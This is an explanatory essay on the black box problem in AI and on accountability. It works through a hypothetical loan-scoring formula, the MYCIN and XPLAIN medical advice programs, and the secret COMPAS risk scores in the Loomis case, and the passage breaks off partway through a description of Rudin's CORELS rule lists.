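# The black box problem in AI: technical explanation and the demand for accountability

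## What engineers and others mean by a black box

In artificial intelligence, the black box problem is the difficulty of finding out why a system produces its outputs. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs a person knows, but whose inner workings they do not know or cannot understand. Most modern AI systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and even their builders often cannot explain what the systems have learned. Banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices nevertheless use automated systems in decisions about people. Engineers have responded with many methods for explaining outputs, but many of the people affected still feel that nobody has explained anything, possibly because the two groups want different things from an explanation.

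### A loan model with nothing hidden

An invented example shows how that can happen. A bank scores loan applicants with the formula

z = 0.5 + 0.8 × (income above €30,000, in units of €10,000) − 1.2 × (missed payments) − 0.6 × (recent address changes)

and approves the loan if z is at least 0. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score into an estimated probability that the applicant will repay, so a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. One applicant earns exactly €30,000, has missed one payment and has moved once. The income term is zero. The missed payment takes the score from 0.5 down to −0.7, and the move takes it down to −1.3, which is a probability of about 0.21. The bank refuses the loan.

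This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its reasoning directly. The arithmetic is also a complete technical explanation, meaning an account of how a system turned an input into an output. Anyone with a calculator can check it, but it leaves four questions open.

The formula doesn't show whether the record was correct. It takes the missed payment as given, so a payment that a clerk booked to the wrong account counts the same as one that was really missed. It also doesn't explain why address changes may count at all. Perhaps people who had moved recently repaid less often in the bank's past data, but other people's repayment history doesn't settle whether the bank should hold a move against someone who moved for a job. Nor do the weights show who set the threshold at zero, which corresponds to a repayment probability of 0.5. That choice was a business judgement.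 If the bank earns g on a loan that the borrower repays and loses l on a loan that goes bad, it breaks even at a repayment probability of l/(g + l), which equals 0.5 only when g and l are the same. A bank that loses five times as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one would want a threshold of about 0.83. Finally, the formula doesn't show who can reverse the decision.

### The engineer's black box and the critic's

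For engineers, the black box began as a convenience. The word history *black box* (2020) traces the phrase to the 1930s, when electronic devices came in black housings. The historian of science Peter Galison told the magazine *Cabinet* (2003) that the modern sense comes from radar work in the Second World War.

Galison (2001), in *Pragmatism at War*, describes how radar builders worked with waves so short that ordinary wires and capacitors were about as long as the waves and acted as antennae. Engineers had to make circuits out of hollow copper boxes and cylinders instead, and they needed physicists to work out how microwaves behaved inside them. The physicists first tried to calculate the electric and magnetic fields in full, but this failed because the shapes were complicated and the engineers kept changing them. Radio engineers already had a method that avoided such calculations. Rather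 than calculate how the cardboard in a loudspeaker vibrates, they replaced the loudspeaker on paper with an "equivalent circuit" that had the same relation between input and output, and ignored the rest. The physicists adopted this method, and after the war Julian Schwinger and Shin'ichiro Tomonaga applied it to particle physics.

In 1949 two writers in the *Bell System Technical Journal* remarked that, to use the new transistor in a circuit, "one needs no knowledge of the physics of the transistor". Petrick's *Building the Black Box* recounts how, over the next two decades, cyberneticians, who studied control and feedback in machines and living things, applied this idea to subjects as far from radio as the human brain. Smith's *Against The Black Box* quotes an example from one of them, W. Ross Ashby, in which a secret, sealed bomb-sight has gone wrong and someone must decide, without opening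 it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. Smith reads this as a picture of hierarchy, in which the engineer has to maintain a device that others do not trust him to understand.

The radar engineers ignored the inside of the box because they had no use for it, but the man with the bomb-sight was ordered not to look inside. Later criticism of automated decisions starts from his position, that of someone who is kept from looking. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the legal scholar Frank Pasquale uses the phrase to mean both the recording device in a plane and a system whose workings are a mystery. He argues that people face both at once, because firms track them ever more closely and keep secret how they label them.

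People now use the phrase "black box" to complain that nobody knows how a system works or that its opacity blocks public scrutiny. Longo and Kudina (2026) separate these two complaints in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*. They think critics conflate them and so look for a system's politics in its code, where it isn't. They compare this mistake to that of Gilbert Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university. They point out that the public may learn nothing from released code, while ride-hailing drivers learn to work around surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm.

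The loan model only partly supports their view. Full disclosure left the four questions unanswered, as they would expect. But if the bank had kept its formula secret, applicants would not have known that address changes count, and so could not have asked why. In a post for the LSE Media Policy Project (2016), Pasquale suggests a middle course, which is roughly the radar engineers' method applied by a regulator. He argues that even when no one can understand an algorithm, people can inspect the data that go into it, restrict where it is used, and demand outputs that avoid unequal effects on different groups.

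### What a developer knows about a trained model

A machine learning developer chooses the model's architecture, which is its general form (a decision tree, say, or a neural network), and a training objective, which is a numerical measure of error that training should reduce. The developer also chooses the learning algorithm and the data. Training then sets the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. As the philosopher Zednik (2019) explains in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, developers do not decide the parameters' final values, and to that extent do not decide how the system solves its problem.

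They can read every one of those values, though. The loan model has four: the constant 0.5 and the three weights. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, and its developers could print any of them. But they don't know what the numbers jointly represent. The parameters interact, so the effect of changing one depends on many others, and what a network has learned about the world may be spread across thousands of them. Lo (2022), in *The paradoxical transparency of opaque machine learning*, contrasts this with ordinary software. A large program can also become too complex for anyone to understand fully, but programmers wrote each statement in it for a purpose. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a data scientist might guess that one node responds to a slanted stroke. Lo considers this kind of interpretation impossible for a network with billions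 of parameters, which is too strong as a general claim, since researchers have worked out some of what language models compute.

Even simple models have this problem to a small degree. Developers commonly apply regularisation, a technique that shrinks a model's weights so that it does not fit chance patterns in its training data. In Lo's example of a model that predicts the price of flats, location may have a larger weight than the number of rooms before regularisation and a smaller one after it. If the bank's developers had obtained the −0.6 for an address change by training, it would not directly measure how much riskier a move makes a person, because a different regularisation setting could have produced a different number from the same data.

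Zednik describes an experiment in which researchers had complete access to a system but still had to investigate how it worked. Hupkes and colleagues (2018) studied networks that could evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading one symbol at a time, but nobody knew what procedure the networks used. One candidate was to finish each bracket before moving outwards: 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. The other was to keep a running total and flip the signs where a bracket requires it: 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. Both procedures end at −1, so the output doesn't show which one a network used, but the intermediate values do. Just after the symbol 3, a network that finishes brackets should hold −1, and one that keeps a running total should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and the readings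 fitted the running total better.

Engineers can reasonably reply that they can do most of their job without putting the weights into words. They can log a decision and reproduce it. They can change one input, hold the others fixed and watch the output. They can measure the error rate on cases left out of training, compare that rate between groups of people, and retrain the system when the data prove faulty. A bank that once lent to people with scores near −1.3 can count how many of them repaid. If about 21 in 100 did, the estimate is sound at that point on the scale.

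Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend this position in one of the hardest cases for it. The Event Horizon Telescope links radio dishes around the world, and its data are so sparse that many very different images would fit them. Algorithms have to fill the gaps with assumptions, and nobody can check the images against the black hole directly. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers could still rely on an opaque machine-learning method, provided that other methods independently check its results, and that there would then be little need to insist on explainable methods. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that researchers may believe the results of a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not they understand its inner workings. Scientists have long trusted instruments such as microscopes on similar grounds.

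Much depends on the proviso about independent checks. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of the tanks. It would have passed any test that used more photographs from the same two days. The bank has a similar problem. Once the model is in use, the bank refuses everyone who scores below zero and never finds out whether they would have repaid, so it stops getting the evidence that could correct the model in exactly the cases where applicants complain.

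Even if the checks are in place and the system does well, von Eschenbach (2021) argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* that this makes the system reliable but not fit to trust. His example is a client who entrusts money to a broker. The broker earns a good return by investing in coal, knowing that the client is committed to fighting climate change. The client may rightly feel betrayed, because trust concerns how and why someone does a thing as well as whether they succeed. Von Eschenbach concludes that trust requires transparency, so opaque systems do not qualify. The example doesn't fully support this conclusion. The broker disregarded the client's values, and the client could know every trade in detail and still object. The example is a better argument for asking people to give their reasons than for opening up a mechanism.

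### Opaque to whom

Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity. Companies and states may keep a system secret, the people who look at it may lack the technical skill to read it, or a machine learning system may be too large and complex for even experts to follow. A court order can lift secrecy, and education or a hired expert can make up for a lack of skill, but neither does much about complexity. The bank's formula is opaque to the applicant if the bank withholds it or if the applicant does not know what a weighted sum is. Complexity would be a barrier only if the bank replaced the formula with something like a large neural network.

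Lo also argues that if the people who trained a network cannot interpret it, an outside auditor with the same access to the training process starts at no great disadvantage. Insiders do know more about how they collected the data, which model they chose and how they configured it, and which features they specified. But they can explain all of this, and the law could require companies to disclose it. The argument depends on such a legal duty. Without one, a company can hide a simple choice by saying that neural networks are hard to understand, and Lo acknowledges that institutions can conceal deception in this way.

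Burrell's forms already suggest that opacity depends on who is looking. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) built this into his definition, which Zednik adopts. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The same system can therefore be opaque to an applicant and clear to an analyst. Humphreys left the relevant elements undefined. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in the process that leads from input to output, and counts it as relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final result. Depending on the person, the relevant elements may be hardware components, parameter values, learned categories or features of the outside world, and for many people they do not include parameter values.

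To work out who needs what information, Zednik borrows a list of six roles from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), who also use a loan system as their example. Operators, such as bank tellers, enter the inputs and receive the outputs. Executors make the decision based on the output. The loan applicant is a decision-subject, and earlier customers whose records were used to train the system are data-subjects. Creators build and maintain the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. People in these roles face different problems when they lack information about the system. A teller who enters a date of birth in the wrong format gets a meaningless result, and an examiner who cannot discover whether the system links a foreign birthplace to high risk cannot stop it from discriminating.

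Zednik then matches these roles with four questions from David Marr, a vision scientist who in 1982 set out what it takes to explain a system that processes information. The table applies them to the refused loan.

| Question | What an answer describes | The answer for the refused applicant | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | The mapping from inputs to outputs | €30,000, one missed payment and one move give −1.3 | Operators |
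| Why does it do that? | The pattern in the world that the mapping tracks | Past borrowers with missed payments and recent moves repaid less often | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
| How does it do it? | The steps between input and output | It adds three weighted terms to 0.5 and compares the sum with 0 | Creators |
| Where does it do it? | The physical parts that carry out the steps | A particular server | Creators, and at times people concerned about which country holds their data |

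As a result, most people outside the engineering team don't need to see inside the system. Zednik says they should be "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and now operates. A loan applicant gains more from hearing that recent house moves were associated with missed repayments than from a list of the model's weights.

This improves on treating transparency as a single quantity that a system has more or less of, but it does not answer all four of the applicant's questions. In Marr's sense, address changes count because they correlate with something. The applicant asked why they *may* count, and a correlation alone cannot answer that, however strong it is. Examiners who look for discrimination come closer, but they too need a standard from outside the model, such as a law that forbids certain grounds. The accuracy of the record is a fact about a particular run of the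 program. Kathleen Creel (2020) does account for this kind of fact. She treats knowledge of how a program ran, including the hardware and input data it used, as a separate kind of transparency alongside knowledge of the algorithm and of the code. The choice of threshold and the power to reverse a decision are facts about the bank.

### Explaining a decision and answering for it

A justification gives reasons why a decision, or the rule behind it, is right or acceptable. A technical explanation, such as "Your move lowered the score by 0.6", describes how the decision came about. "We count moves because they improve our predictions, the law allows it, and we checked that the rule does not work against people who rent" would be a justification, whether or not it is a good one. People can dispute a justification on grounds unrelated to computing.

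Accountability also requires someone to whom the justification is given. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complains that the word has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often cannot punish anyone but may still secure redress. Bovens requires that consequences be possible because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

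Transparency alone does not meet this standard. A bank that published its formula on its website would give everyone a technical explanation, but it would not have to answer to anyone, because no particular forum would be examining it. Consulting customers before introducing the model would not be enough either. Bovens classes that as participation, which may be valuable, but accountability in his sense concerns what an actor has already done. The actor is always a person or an organisation, so the conduct in question is that of the bank, which chose the data, set the threshold and decided to let a score determine the outcome.

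The three things can therefore occur separately. A bank employee who doesn't understand neural networks might still check the payment record, listen to the applicant and overturn the refusal. The applicant would then have contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed, with hardly any technical explanation. The reverse happens when a formula is published but applicants have no one to complain to. The three are not entirely independent, because a forum sometimes needs technical evidence to judge conduct. A court could not decide whether a lender penalises foreign birthplaces, for example, unless someone had examined the lender's data, its model or its pattern of decisions. Observation is needed to establish how often the missing element is technical evidence, a reason or a responsible person.

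Engineers and the people affected by their systems may often ask different questions, so a good answer to one may not answer the other. We can test this claim by looking at which models people accept. If both groups wanted the same thing, people should generally accept decisions from models they can understand and resist decisions from models nobody can understand. If the claim is right, people should sometimes have good reason to reject a model they understand, and should sometimes be willing to work with an opaque one because someone they can reach is accountable for the results.

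## MYCIN: a program that could recite its rules but not justify them

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis. Doctors often have to choose a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism, and MYCIN's developers had considerable evidence that doctors often chose badly. The program had no trained parameters. Medical experts and programmers wrote its rules one at a time, and a doctor could ask to see any of them in English. If people mainly want to see how a system reaches its outputs, MYCIN should have satisfied them.

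### Rules, goals and certainty factors

A typical rule, Rule 009, uses an organism's shape and its reaction to the gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. If the stain is negative and the organism is a coccus (round), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program turned such rules into English. It stored them as code in the programming language LISP, using only about 60 standard elements, each of which had an English template with blanks to fill in.

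MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It collected all the rules that could settle the goal and checked their premises. Each premise that it could not yet confirm became a new goal, with its own rules. When it reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, it printed a question.

The 0.8 in Rule 009 is a certainty factor. To set one, the developers asked an expert how much more strongly he or she would believe the conclusion after learning that the premises were true. In terms of probability, this is roughly

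(P(h | e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)),

where h is the conclusion and e the evidence. It measures how much of the remaining doubt the evidence removes. If the probability is 0.2 before and 0.84 after, the factor is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. When two rules with factors x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them as x + y(1 − x), so two weak rules at 0.1 gave 0.19. That was just short of 0.2, the level below which the program ignored a possibility.

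MYCIN's certainty factors were not really probabilities, as the developers admit in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of their 1984 book on the project. When experts set the factors, they also considered how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated. A doctor who saw 0.8 on the screen therefore could not tell whether the organism was likely to be present or just dangerous to leave untreated.

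### One consultation

Scott and colleagues print part of a session in which the doctor has already answered 14 questions. Question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category and prints Rule 037. It has already established three of the rule's premises: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

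The doctor types WHY again, and MYCIN explains the goal one level up. It is finding the category in order to determine the organism's identity, and it prints Rule 003, which compares the organism with known members of that category. Next the doctor types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program established the third premise of Rule 037, and MYCIN replies that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. Finally, the doctor types HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, and MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

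To produce these answers, the program kept a tree of its goals, with the rules it had tried under each goal. It answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. The result was a trace, a record of the steps the program had taken. A doctor who had mistyped a laboratory result could follow the HOW answers back to the mistake. The same facility would have helped the refused loan applicant, who suspected that a clerk had booked a payment to the wrong account.

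### The evaluation, and why hospitals never used the program

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases, and the researchers wrote a summary of each. MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each recommended treatment from the summaries alone. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

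| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 in total |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
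| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings and the best specialist received 50, a difference too small to rank them on ten cases. But the study is good evidence that the program performed at about the level of specialists on this task. The evaluators also disagreed a great deal. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it recommended penicillin alone. Four evaluators had chosen the same, and the other four wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. They seem to have disagreed about how much risk to accept, which is more a matter of reasons than of calculation. The study did not test MYCIN's explanations, because the evaluators saw only the prescriptions.

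Even so, no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. The developers cancelled their plan to test it on the wards, so doctors there never had the chance to reject it. MYCIN also had an explanation facility, so the common claim that doctors rejected it because it could not explain itself doesn't fit the record. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, the developers say they expected doctors to find it unacceptable for "mundane reasons". Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they would have had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were also leaving Stanford, money for extending the rules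 was hard to find, and the developers had become more interested in building something new.

This is the developers' forecast, not a trial result, but their next program gives it some support. ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy, replaced a form that doctors already had to fill in, and it took them only five to seven minutes at the terminal. It was in limited use at Stanford's cancer clinic from 1981. MYCIN's fate was not unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any such programs were then actively advising physicians.

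The common story may come from what doctors said they wanted. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate possible requirements for an advice program on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its advice came first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. Being easy to learn and use scored only 0.35, although MYCIN's developers thought the effort it required would be one of the main reasons it failed. The sample was not typical, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on computers in medicine. The survey is decent evidence that doctors valued explanations, but it can't show that better ones would have led doctors to use MYCIN on the wards.

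### The tetracycline rule

Doctors had reason to want explanations, since they, not the program, would have to answer for a prescription. The developers also knew of legal guidelines against prescribing a drug without understanding why it was appropriate. The limits of MYCIN's explanations became clear when one of its developers tried to use its rules to teach medical students.

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983) uses the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline" as its example. The rule had puzzled Clancey since 1975, his first year on the project. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

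Tetracycline binds to growing bone and tooth tissue, which permanently discolours the child's teeth. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should avoid the drug. MYCIN's rule omits these steps and goes straight from the patient's age to the prohibition. A doctor who asked why the program needed the patient's age could see the rule, but asking WHY again would only have brought up the goals above it, such as choosing a treatment. Clancey points out that WHY had only one meaning in MYCIN, roughly "How is this information useful?" The program could not answer a doctor who meant "Why is this rule right?"

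The difference matters most when a doctor should break the rule. Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that may be fatal and tetracycline is the best drug available. A doctor who knows that the rule exists to protect teeth can see that the child's life matters more and prescribe the drug. MYCIN could not make that exception unless someone had written another rule for it. The missing reason is a justification, and not just more technical detail, because the step from "it stains teeth" to "don't prescribe it" is a value judgement, and a doctor has to know about it to weigh it against anything else.

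Wallis and Shortliffe mention another rule that, like the one against tetracycline, left out its reason. It recommended carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, another kind of antibiotic, but did not record that the two drugs reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The order of MYCIN's reasoning could be even harder to explain. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids simply because someone had entered the alcoholism rule first.

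Clancey found that experienced physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively, so the developers had not been careless in leaving the reasons out. Physicians did not need to think about tooth tissue every time they treated a child. MYCIN's results on the meningitis cases suggest that it did not need the reason to give good advice either.

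The developers sometimes attached a note to a rule, giving the rule's author, a justification and references to the literature, but MYCIN could only print the note. This could help a doctor who had forgotten why the rule was there. However, the program could not use the note to recognise an exception, and the note would stay the same if someone later changed the rule.

### A program that kept its reasons

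William Swartout tried to solve this problem with a program called XPLAIN. He worked on the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the advisor and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Swartout (1983) reports in *XPLAIN* that some asked how the program calculated a figure, some did not understand its questions, and others wanted a justification. One asked, "Why do we want to make a temporary reduction?" Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program's advice was based on this fact, but the fact itself was not in the program.

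Swartout compares such a program to a recipe. A cook can follow the recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder does. Whoever wrote the recipe presumably knew but left it out. Swartout solved this by having a second program write the advisor and record its reasons. He gave this automatic programmer two separate bodies of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, for example that both digitalis and high blood calcium make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be fatal. The domain principles held methods, such as how to anticipate that a patient will be unusually sensitive to a drug and adjust the dose. Starting from an abstract goal, the automatic programmer combined facts and methods step by step until it had working code. When a user asked why the advisor checked calcium, XPLAIN could trace the check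 through this record to the danger it was meant to avoid.

Nobody could add this facility to a finished program. Someone had to write down the facts and methods separately, in a form the automatic programmer could use, and then generate the advisor again from the beginning. Swartout did this for major portions of the digitalis program. Most of the principles for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also work for other drugs with a different set of facts. But XPLAIN did not deal with users who misunderstood a question, and it could justify its advice only from what Swartout had given it, so a doctor who doubted one of the principles would still have had to ask a person.

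### What a trace is good for

Burrell's three forms of opacity (secrecy, lack of skill and complexity) do not explain why MYCIN could not answer the doctor's "why". Its rules were open to inspection, written in English and short enough to read. The reason the doctor wanted, damage to children's teeth, was not part of any step the program carried out, so inspecting those steps could not have revealed it. This result covers only one kind of question, and nobody found out how often doctors on a ward would have asked it.

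Engineers can reply that a trace helps find errors, which a justification can't do. If MYCIN recommends the wrong drug, someone has to find the cause, which may be one of its hundreds of rules or a mistyped answer. A few HOW commands lead to it, whereas an essay on the chemistry of tetracycline wouldn't help. The developers relied on this use of traces. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, experts found it much easier to correct the rules while looking at a particular case than in the abstract. A doctor who already knows how tetracycline affects teeth may also need only the rule.

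The reply is right about finding a suspect rule, but the developer then has to decide whether the rule is wrong. One of MYCIN's rules was a table that converted the protein level in a patient's spinal fluid into certainty factors for bacterial, viral, fungal and tubercular meningitis. Clancey argues that a physician new to the project could hardly change this table without first learning why it was correct. When he and a colleague reorganised MYCIN's rules for a successor program, they had the complete rules but still needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

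## Secret scores in American courts: COMPAS and the Houston teacher ratings

Two American court cases concern scores whose developers could have explained the calculation in full but kept it secret. In Wisconsin, a judge cited a COMPAS score when sending a man to prison. In Houston, a school district pushed out teachers because of ratings that neither they nor the district could recalculate. Burrell thought a court order could lift opacity that comes from secrecy, but neither court ordered the company to disclose anything. The teachers still largely got what they wanted, but the prisoner did not.

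### What COMPAS measures

Northpointe, a company that now trades as equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help prison and probation staff decide how to place, supervise and treat offenders. It produces a report based on the person's criminal file and an interview. One part of the report covers needs, such as housing or treatment for drug use. The other has bars that rate, from one to ten, the person's risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and committing a violent crime.

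Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the general form of the violence score from Northpointe's guide for practitioners. Slightly tidied, it is

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance.

Northpointe does not publish the weights or how it calculates the last three terms, which are subscales that each combine several answers. The program then converts the result to a score from one to ten by comparing it with other people's results.

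This is close in form to the bank's loan formula. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the same point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Experts designed COMPAS by hand, without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could read the model if the company released it.

Outsiders disagree about how many answers affect the COMPAS risk score. The questionnaire yields 137 items, and critics have often written as if the score used them all. *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant's reply to one such study, puts the number of inputs at six and says most of the other items concern needs. Rudin and her co-authors count up to 26 items behind the violence score. Both figures may be right if the company counts a whole subscale as one input.

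Some of the questions are very personal, such as how hard the person finds it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage and whether their mother was ever arrested. The company collects these answers while keeping its weights secret, an arrangement that Pasquale called the black box society.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide the severity of a sentence or whether to send someone to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to consider them in sentencing. The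 judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record under supervision and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He said that he could not check the score's accuracy, that it described a group instead of him, and that it took his gender into account. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score.

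The Wisconsin Supreme Court, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could at least check the information that went into the score, because his report listed 21 questions with their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could also use other evidence to argue that the score was wrong, and the judge had seen the same assessment he had. The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used gender, and neither could prove its version because the method was secret. The court nevertheless accepted that including gender made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often on average.

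Under the court's conditions, a judge may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not be the deciding factor, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every background report with a COMPAS score must also carry a written warning that Northpointe keeps the weights secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies suggest they may overstate the risk for minority offenders. The warning must also state that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

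These warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but no way to work out how much to discount a particular score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. The court had also refused, over Abrahamson's objection, to let Northpointe submit a brief.

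The secrecy also made it hard for the trial judge to use the score sensibly. The judge said that COMPAS had reinforced an assessment that already drew on Loomis's record. But according to Northpointe's guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so the score may have counted the same record again. When Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to reconstruct the formula from public data, they found only a weak dependence on criminal history, which would mean that the scores depended mainly on something else. A judge who had the weights could tell which account was right. The weights would also show that the risk scores leave out the current charge, which Rudin suspects many judges do not know.

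Being able to check the answers is not enough either. A parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, and in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), Rebecca Wexler quotes the board's concern about a "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Rodríguez later noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form, but by Rudin, Wang and Coker's account, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

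Mistakes of this kind are probably common. If staff get one answer in a hundred wrong, and the errors are independent, a 130-item form has about a 73% chance of containing at least one error. For the 26 items behind the violence score, the chance is about 23%. Someone has to recalculate the score to find out whether a given error matters.

### How well the score predicts

Northpointe could defend a secret score by showing that it predicted reoffending accurately. A common test measures how often a person who reoffended had a higher score than one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and equivant cites 0.70 as the accepted standard for such tools. A 2010 study for California's prison system found that COMPAS's general score reached 0.70 but its violence score did not. An earlier California study had found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending in the state, while New York judged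 its accuracy satisfactory.

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was far more likely to have rated Black defendants than white ones as high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it was more likely to have rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores were equally accurate for both groups, in that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's race. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had used faulty statistics. Both sides' figures can be correct, because these measures of fairness conflict when the groups have different rates of rearrest. Rudin, Wang and Coker add that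 simply predicting arrest for everyone aged 24 or under produces a similar but smaller gap. In Broward County, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones.

ProPublica had also fitted a statistical model to the scores and concluded that race raised them even after allowing for age and criminal history. The model assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount, as the formula in Northpointe's guide implies. Rudin and her co-authors plotted the scores against age and found that the lowest scores at each age fell steeply among young adults and more gently later. They argue that ProPublica could have mistaken this effect of age for an effect of race. Northpointe answered that the guide gave only an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) object in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*,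 "It is an equation!" They cannot confirm their own reconstruction either, since they lack the formula and many of the questionnaire answers, but publishing the formula would have settled the point about age.

### Three readable rules

Rudin's larger argument is that courts do not need a secret formula. With colleagues she developed CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules from data. From the Broward County records it produced this one:

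- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules),

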